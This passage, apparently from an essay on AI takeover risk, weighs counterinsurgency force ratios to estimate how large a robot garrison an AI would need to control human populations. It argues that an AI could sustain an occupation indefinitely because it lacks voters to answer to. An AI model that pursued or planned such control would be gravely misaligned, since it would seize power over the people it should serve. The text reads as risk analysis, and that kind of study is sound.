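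The estimate of 165 million also has the weaknesses of the rule behind it. Friedman found no force density at which success became markedly more likely, and the forces in the table range from 23 million to 446 million people. No robot garrison has ever controlled a town, so counting one robot as two people could overestimate or underestimate what robots can do. A robot that remembers every face and cannot be bribed may be worth more than two soldiers, but one that cannot tell civilians from fighters may do more harm than good, because indiscriminate violence can drive people to resist.

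The ratios come from governments that had to answer to their own people. France had broken up most of the rebel army in Algeria by 1960, but it was losing the will to keep replacing conscripts. An AI would have no voters or soldiers' families to satisfy, so it could keep a force in place for decades as long as it could repair the machines. It also wouldn't have to build a local government that could survive its departure, which most of the occupations Edelstein studied failed to do.
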